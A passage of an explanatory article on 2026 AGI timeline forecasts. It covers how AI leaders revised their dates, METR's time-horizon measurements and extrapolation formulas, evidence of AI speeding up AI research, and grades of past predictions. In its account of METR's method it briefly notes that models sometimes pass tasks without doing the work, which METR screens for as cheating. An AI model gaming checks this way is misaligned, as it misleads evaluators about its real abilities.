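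Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, while Legg puts the chance that it will take until after 2028 at 35%. If both men still use these definitions, Hassabis has become the more optimistic, because he gives almost the same date under a definition that is much harder to meet.

### How the dates have moved

No one else in the table has changed his estimate as often as Hassabis did within a year.

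| When he spoke | Hassabis's estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The January figure comes from Kahn, and the February one from MirTesen's *Демис Хассабис*, a weak source. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives the other three. The October figure comes from an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, in which Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The magazine put his previous estimate at three to five years. Free Press Journal calls the exact sequence disputed because other outlets cite longer estimates, but the reports may refer to different months, since three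 to five years would fit what he said in May.

Between January and October, the far end of his range moved more than six years closer. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and AI improved a lot in 2026. But a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably reacting too slowly, because his earlier estimates should already have included whatever he could have foreseen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi likewise thinks the many people who shortened their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when AI companies were already describing how fast their work was going.

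In May, Hassabis acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously, Tom's Guide reports. That is a reason to be cautious about his tone, but it doesn't mean that he gave a date he didn't believe.

Amodei's dates have moved slightly in the other direction. In January 2025, he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, that is, between January 2027 and January 2028. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which gives the same dates. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving predictably with computing power for "only a year or two longer". That would be between June 2027 and June 2028, five months later than his previous dates.

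He sounded more confident in June, however. In January he said how early powerful AI might come, and in June he said when it would probably come, provided the trend continued. The two statements are consistent, because he could think it might come in January 2027 but will more likely come later that year.

Anthropic's forecast looks the worst. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected AI in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match Nobel laureates in most disciplines and be able to work through a computer as a person does. AI has since done remarkable things in mathematics, but Anthropic's own Fable 5.2 still fails at more than half of the freelance projects. AI would have to improve enormously in a few months for the forecast to come true.

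Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down. In September he called the exponential growth of AI a warning sign, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026). If companies or governments took his advice, powerful AI might arrive years after 2028 even if he was right about the technology. Most of these forecasters don't say whether they assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down, so it would be unclear how to score their forecasts after a slowdown.

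Musk has moved one forecast later and another earlier, and the latest date for both is now 2027. In April 2024, he forecast AI smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares that forecast with the August post and says Musk has just "quietly" pushed the date back to 2027. Báo Mới's *Elon Musk dự đoán trí tuệ nhân tạo sẽ 'vượt qua'* supports this. It reports Musk's later forecast, made at Davos in January 2026, that a single system would be smarter than anyone by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. But his date for AI doing any task that doesn't involve atoms moved earlier, from January 2029 to the end of 2027.

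OpenAI hasn't moved its target of March 2028 since it announced it in October 2025.

Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. This sounds modest, but odds make it clearer how much his mind changed. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 65% means odds of

$$\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 1.86$$

to 1. To justify the change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, Legg would have to think that the new evidence was nearly twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as it would be if AGI is further off.

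Inc. Russia links the revision to a series of scientific results in November. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The first version of the proof had over 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. By 27 November, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't yet recognised it.

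A correct AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very strong evidence that AI can make discoveries. Like the FrontierMath scores, though, it would be weaker evidence about when AI will do any non-physical task.

Patel changed his forecast the most among those who had doubted the short dates. He says that earlier in 2026 he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that he changed his mind over three months, largely because he saw AI improve at work that computers can check. Unlike Altman and Amodei, he doesn't run a company whose value depends on people believing in fast progress.

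That interest was unusually visible in November, when Anthropic was about to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reports that Amodei said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Investors have an obvious reason to discount a forecast made during a share sale. But Amodei was also publicly asking the industry to slow down that autumn, which is hard to explain if he only wanted to raise the share price.

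### Hedges that came and went

News reports have often made these forecasts sound more certain or more sweeping than they were. Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be surprised not to see models doing things people can't. *Fortune* ran this under a headline saying he thought AI would "surpass human intelligence by 2030". It published the story in September 2025 and again in June 2026, when it called the forecast possibly his "boldest prediction yet". Readers who missed the note at the end would have thought the forecast was nine months newer than it was.

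In November 2026, Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI had not been as smart as our best scientists in most cases, but that now it was smarter in most cases. Dir.bg's headline, *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* ("Sam Altman claims that artificial intelligence is already smarter than the best scientists"), omits "in most cases". The omission matters because an AI that was better in 60% of cases would be very useful, but a laboratory would still need its scientists for the other 40%.

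Hassabis's range of two to three years from October 2026 ends between October 2028 and October 2029. Tom's Guide used only the early end in its headline, which said that human-level AI "could" arrive by 2028. A version of the headline for search engines dropped the "could" and said that he "predicts AGI by 2028".

Ingham's (2026) report on Musk's July interview, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, uses "will" in the headline and "may" in the summary below it. If AI has not surpassed human intelligence by 2031, only the forecast with "will" would be false.

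Journalists have sometimes softened a forecast too. Musk wrote in August that AI "will" do anything digital at a superhuman level. Free Press Journal reported this as a claim that AI would match or exceed people across "nearly every category" of digital work, which allows for exceptions Musk hadn't made. It also repeated a list of fields he had supposedly named, including law, accounting and customer support, but the list came from a summary circulating on X, and Musk's post names no fields.

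Amodei hedges more in his writing than in reports of his speech. At Davos, according to Kahn, he told an audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. Kahn paraphrases most of this, so Amodei may have qualified it. In his essay of the same month, he wrote that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. The deadline for the software developer forecast is January 2027, only weeks away.

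Legg's is the only current forecast here that gives a probability, which makes it much more informative than "could" or "soon". If he assigned 65% to many such events, we could check whether about 65% of them happened. We can't check a single forecast this way, and if AGI doesn't arrive by 2028, that won't show he was wrong, since he gives that outcome a 35% chance.

thezvi thinks there is a "substantial chance" in 2027 of a superintelligence that could automate AI research or even do all digital tasks, but he puts the chance of automated AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He is about as alarmed by the pace of AI as anyone who writes about it regularly. If he is right, Musk's unqualified forecast for the end of 2027 has a less than even chance of coming true.

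### What the doubters say is missing

LeCun objects more to the method than to the date. At Davos in January, he said that AI would never match human intelligence if developers relied on LLMs or on text alone. He thinks AI needs what researchers call a world model, which predicts what will probably happen next and what an action will cause. Kahn quotes him as saying that he can't imagine building agents without this ability, because people plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is trying to train such models on video. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since his company will be worth more if language models stop improving.

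Evidence from 2026 partly contradicts him. Agents based on language models now finish many freelance projects to a client's standard, so some kind of planning must be possible without the approach he recommends. But they still do worst on work like architectural drawings and 3D models, roughly where one would expect a weak grasp of physical space to cause trouble.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their dates suggest. In January, Hassabis also said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". The missing abilities he listed included learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In April he named much the same problems and added that AI was too inconsistent. Both men could be right if someone finds the breakthroughs by 2029.

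Continual learning is probably the most important item on Hassabis's list for ordinary work. A model's underlying knowledge doesn't change when it does a job. A new employee at a translation agency, by contrast, might learn in her first week that one client hates semicolons, and by her second year know hundreds of such things, many of which she has never written down. An AI system can keep notes and read them before each job, but it may miss the relevant one or fail to connect it with another. Tom's Guide describes this as a weakness even of systems that can take in a lot of text at once. Better notes might be enough for AI to do most jobs without the breakthrough Hassabis wants.

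Karpathy named the same problem on Patel's podcast in October 2025, when he put AGI about a decade away. He also thought agents were too weak at using a computer and at handling anything other than text. Computer use has improved a great deal since, which somewhat weakens at least one of his reasons. He also gave his estimate before Hassabis, Legg and Patel announced in 2026 that they had changed their minds.

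Marcus gives no date of his own for AGI. He says machines still struggle with countless things smart people can usually do, such as not making things up and, for the smartest people, writing novels and articles worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. At the end of 2024 he had put ten challenges to the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, some that ordinary people could meet and some that only exceptional people could.

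Marcus's objection that AI invents facts matters even if the standard is an average worker, because an AI that does this is unreliable at nearly all office work. His example of prize-winning novels matters only if the standard is the best human experts, but Musk did say "superhuman", so Marcus can fairly apply that standard.

Marcus also offered Musk a $1 million bet after both the 2024 and 2026 forecasts and got no reply. The offers show that Marcus is serious, but we can't infer much from Musk's silence about whether he believes his forecast, since $1 million is trivial to him.

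### Claims that it has already happened

By the second half of 2026, Musk and Altman were also saying that AI had already reached some of these milestones. In July, Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). People use "singularity" for a point at which AI far surpasses human abilities and technology begins to advance too fast for anyone to follow. On 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced his proof, Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived.

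El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk didn't name the model he meant or give any specific evidence. LeCun replied sarcastically that we still don't have level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere in any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good reply to a claim of general superintelligence, but it doesn't answer Musk's August forecast, which excluded anything that requires shaping atoms. Driving is a borderline case, though, because most of the difficulty lies in seeing and deciding.

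Musk doesn't seem to think that everything he predicted has come true. Later in November he wrote, this time without giving a date, that superintelligence and robots "will vastly outperform humans in all fields of human activity", as AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports. He apparently used "superintelligence" both for a system that can prove a famous theorem and for one that can do everything. His forecasts came true early if proving a theorem is enough, but anyone waiting for a system that can do everything will have to wait until at least the end of 2027.

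Altman made the most recent forecast on 1 December, at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business in Las Vegas. He said that OpenAI's next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026). He also said that by the end of 2027 "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", as quoted in Rediff's *Sam Altman Predicts AI Will Fuel* (2026). Unlike the other forecasts, this one is about people's expectations, so a pollster could test it by asking the same questions in December 2026 and December 2027. But Altman didn't say whose expectations he meant, or how much they would have to change.

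## How short timelines are calculated

The length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. Many people who expect very capable AI soon extend this trend until it reaches tasks that take a person a month or more. Some also expect the trend to steepen, because AI companies now use AI in their own research.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The trend comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow worker less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people took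 one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean would be two hours and the ordinary average more than three. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses estimates.

Next, METR has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and software checks whether each attempt succeeded. Models sometimes pass without doing the work, so METR searches the attempts for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before the results are final.

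METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task. One way to write it is

$$p(L) = \frac{1}{1 + (L/H)^k}$$

where $L$ is how long the task takes a person, $p$ is the chance that the AI completes it, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance is exactly one half when $L = H$. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the same curve reaches 80%. The two can be very far apart. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

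A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about five hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster, if it finishes at all. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

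### Extending the trend

If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Solving for the time it takes to reach tasks of length $L$ gives

$$t = D \log_2\frac{L}{H_0}$$

Forecasters disagree about $D$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and got 196 days, or about 6.4 months, for the long-run trend. The recent trend is faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information,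 puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when Anthropic released it in February 2026. The horizon has to grow about 13.9 times to reach 167 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings ($2^{3.8} \approx 13.9$). This takes 15 months, until May 2027, if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly 27 months, until spring 2028, if it doubles every seven.

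In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, can do tasks about four hours long with 80% success. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra, which could do tasks about a working week long, according to METR's November update. The table uses 40 hours for the week and Astra's September release as the starting point.

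| Starting point | Success rate | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks if $D$ = 4 months | If $D$ = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 50% | 3.8 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 hours, March 2026 | 80% | 5.4 | End of 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 50% | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |

If the 80% horizon was closer to three hours than four, its first date would move later by less than two months and its second by about three months.

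Starting from 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time predicts about 40 hours by September, and a seven-month one predicts 24. The September measurement of a week or so closely fits the four-month trend, but METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the February and September measurements aren't strictly comparable.

In January, Cotra based a forecast on the slower trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she had joined METR and already thought her forecast was much too low.

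The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, gives similar doubling times. Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

### How much the errors matter

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to measure a model, METR needs some tasks it can do and some it can't. The suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours would be unreliable until it added longer tasks.

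Because the formula uses the logarithm of the horizon, getting the horizon wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. At four months per doubling, a true horizon of 66 hours would have meant month-long tasks by July 2026, and one of 5.3 hours would mean them by October 2027. The earlier date has already passed, and METR's latest figure is still about a week. Using a seven-month doubling time instead of a four-month one delays the date by nearly a year.

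The human timings may also be wrong. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much timing errors could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

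Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact number of hours, but a weaker reason to distrust the pace. However, the reanalysis is only a blog post, and AI wrote most of its code, so someone should repeat it.

Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

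Progress sped up once AI got past 30 minutes, when one might have expected it to slow. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, from 4 minutes to 40. It then rose 18-fold in the 14 months to Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only half as long, the horizon grew faster in the second period.

The success rate matters much more. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that generative AI's main problem is its unreliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 allows a rough estimate. Its 50% and 80% horizons imply that $k$ is about 0.58, so the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. Getting from there to a month would take more than 16 doublings, which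 would last until 2031 even at four months each.

The seven-second figure is only rough, because a small change in the curve would change it a lot. METR also expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so AI should eventually complete long tasks at those rates too. But a forecaster who needs AI to be almost always right can't use the dates in the table.

### From software tasks to any non-physical task

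No time horizon, however long, would show that AI can do every task, because METR's tasks leave out whole kinds of work, such as video editing. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so they are more like freelancers than employees who already know the project. Most jobs also involve other people and results that software can't score.

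METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to measure horizons outside software, including in self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the date when AI can do *any* task depends on the domain that takes longest. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a thousandth of the one for software, AI needs another ten doublings to catch up in that work. That would delay the date by more than three years at four months per doubling, and by nearly six at seven months.

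The average freelance project in the Remote Labor Index is 28.9 hours long, shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a week. If that horizon applied to freelance work, Astra should have passed more than half of the projects, but it passed about a fifth.

The messiness of real tasks probably explains part of this. According to METR's own list of differences, which Witkin quotes, none of its tasks involve working with or competing against others, and few penalize mistakes or wasting a scarce resource. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

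The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter for forecasts because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when software can check a program or a proof but hard when it takes months to find out whether a research idea was good.

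Data from inside OpenAI allow a comparison of METR's trend with real work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. The last two rows of this table are rough estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses through the two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

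| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. But it was only about two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly grew, so although agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, they got little better at reliably finishing short ones.

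Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He thinks the charts behind short timelines are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

He is right about the current level. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon must double more than nine times to reach a month. That would take until November 2029 if it doubles every four months, or until early 2032 if it doubles every seven. Both dates assume that the horizon will start growing much faster than it has at OpenAI.

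The evidence about pace is more mixed. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they chose harder ones, the success rates understate progress. Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run them.

### When AI speeds up AI research

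If AI does part of the coding and experiments at an AI company, the next model arrives sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. Rodriguez explains this feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

In the formula, the loop makes $D$ shrink over time. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. AI then gets from 12 hours to a month of work in 13 months instead of 15, so the loop makes little difference. It gets to a year of work, or 2,000 hours, in 22 months instead of 30. And if nothing ever limits the process, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, because

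$$4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + \dots = \frac{4}{1 - 0.9} = 40$$

No real process could continue like that, but the calculation shows why people who believe in a strong feedback loop can expect superintelligence within a few years, while others who accept the same current horizon don't.

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic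 using AI to speed up its own development?*).

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

Anthropic had set its threshold for extra safety measures at the point where AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's estimate for October is at or very close to the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra as saying that it seems to have been crossed already, and adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

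Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence.

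The industry as a whole also may not have doubled its pace. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier as a whole. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only some of those inputs.

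AI also seems to speed up individual employees much more than it speeds up their company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort, and a faster employee may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If losing 40% of a team cut its output by 40%, agents would be worth a speedup of about 1.7 times.

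Most of the ideas still come from people. OpenAI's researchers said this was true of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some of those working on the early stage of training had developed a few with an agent. To test whether AI could make research progress alone, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. Newer models might do better, but those two were far from running a research programme.

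METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes some of the acceleration from AI, because AI helped to build the recent models behind that figure. Forecasters who halve it because Anthropic has doubled its pace would count some of the acceleration twice.

### What could slow the trend

METR's measurements show no slowdown so far, but they would be unlikely to reveal one in advance, because growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. METR says that if it fitted a curve that levels off to the current data, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the growth ends.

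One argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. AI companies at first used little computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, the computing power used for it can grow only as fast as the total does, and the horizon may return to its older, slower trend. People who made this argument expected the change in 2026 or 2027. If the 3.6-month figure is right, it hadn't happened by the autumn of 2026.

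Cost could be another limit. At standard prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. That growth clearly can't continue for a year, because each researcher would then be using more than $600,000 worth a day. But use may have grown because researchers are giving agents more to do, not because each task costs more. An article by Anders Cairns Woodruff, on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that AI's improvements haven't come from it becoming less affordable.

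METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times during the investigation.

Computing power depends on chips, data centres and electricity. Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If shortages stretched this to 14 months and growth in AI's time horizon slowed in proportion, the horizon would double every eight months instead of every four. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, AI would then reach month-long tasks in January 2028 instead of May 2027.

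Deliberately halving the pace of progress would have the same effect, whereas a halt would delay the date by however long it lasted. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September to slow down, but US President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, The Indian Express reports. If only one company paused, the date would move by no more than its lead over the others. A pause in releases might not delay the date at all, because companies could keep improving their internal models. Anthropic had already trained three models that were better than any the public had seen.

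## How leaders' past predictions turned out

None of the AI leaders' current forecasts has a deadline before January 2027. But people in the field have been making predictions with deadlines since at least the 1950s, and many of those deadlines have passed.

To grade an expired prediction fairly, we need the speaker's exact words, including any "may" or "could", as well as a deadline and a criterion for deciding whether it came true. We then judge it by how things stood on the deadline, not today. The size and direction of the error also matter, because a forecast that missed by three months is far more useful than one that missed by thirty years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions in much the same way. He leaves the original dates unchanged and, as they pass, marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

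In the table, "late" means the predicted event happened after its deadline, and "false" means it still hasn't happened. A claim is "ungradable" if its wording fits almost any outcome. Some claims are true only by the speaker's own measure, which outsiders can't check.

| Claim | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | False |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (he disputed the quotation): a machine with average human intelligence | 1978 | False |
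| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | False for the job, true for some scans |
| Elon Musk, 2016 onwards: Teslas that drive themselves | 2017, then almost every year | Late at best |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | False |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Ungradable |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False for the industry, late for Anthropic |
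| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | True on its own measure |

### Ninety percent of whose code?

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025, in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" about AI writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

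He gave a number and a deadline of 10 September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean "all the code produced", and its photo caption left "may" out of his twelve-month forecast.

On that reading he was clearly wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote about 30% of US developers' functions in the language Python in December 2024. The estimate comes from software trained to recognise AI's style, which was applied to 80 million contributions to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. For him to be right, the share would have had to triple within nine months, and even at Google, which builds its own AI, it was only about half in autumn 2025.

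| Whose code | When | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | 25% | New code |
| US developers on GitHub | December 2024 | 30% | Python functions |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, an outside estimate |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | A spokesperson's figure |
| Over 400 companies | Early 2026 | 27% | Developers' own estimates |
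| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines |
| Over 400 companies | Spring 2026 | 52% | Developers' own estimates |

Google's two latest figures come from its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*. The 2024 figure comes from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), and the averages across companies come from DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026).

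A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research assessed this version of the prediction a little over seven months after the interview. It concluded that AI wrote around 90% of the lines merged into a shared codebase on a minority of teams, but more like 50% across the company. If all useful code is counted, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the share was probably closer to 90%, but Redwood thinks few listeners would have understood Amodei that way.

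Anthropic later published an official figure. *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote says that company leaders' figures of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. If the merged share was still below 90% in May, Amodei's forecast was taking more than 14 months to come true, over twice as long as he had allowed. He may have been only slightly late if scripts and experimental code are counted.

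Redwood also worked out how much the miss should count against him. "Three to six months" suggests that Amodei thought 4.5 months the likeliest time, which would give him about a 65% chance of being right by six months and a 35% chance of being wrong. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of a miss at 80%. One common way to score forecasts, in units called bits, gives the sceptic a lead of

$$\log_2\frac{0.80}{0.35} \approx 1.2$$

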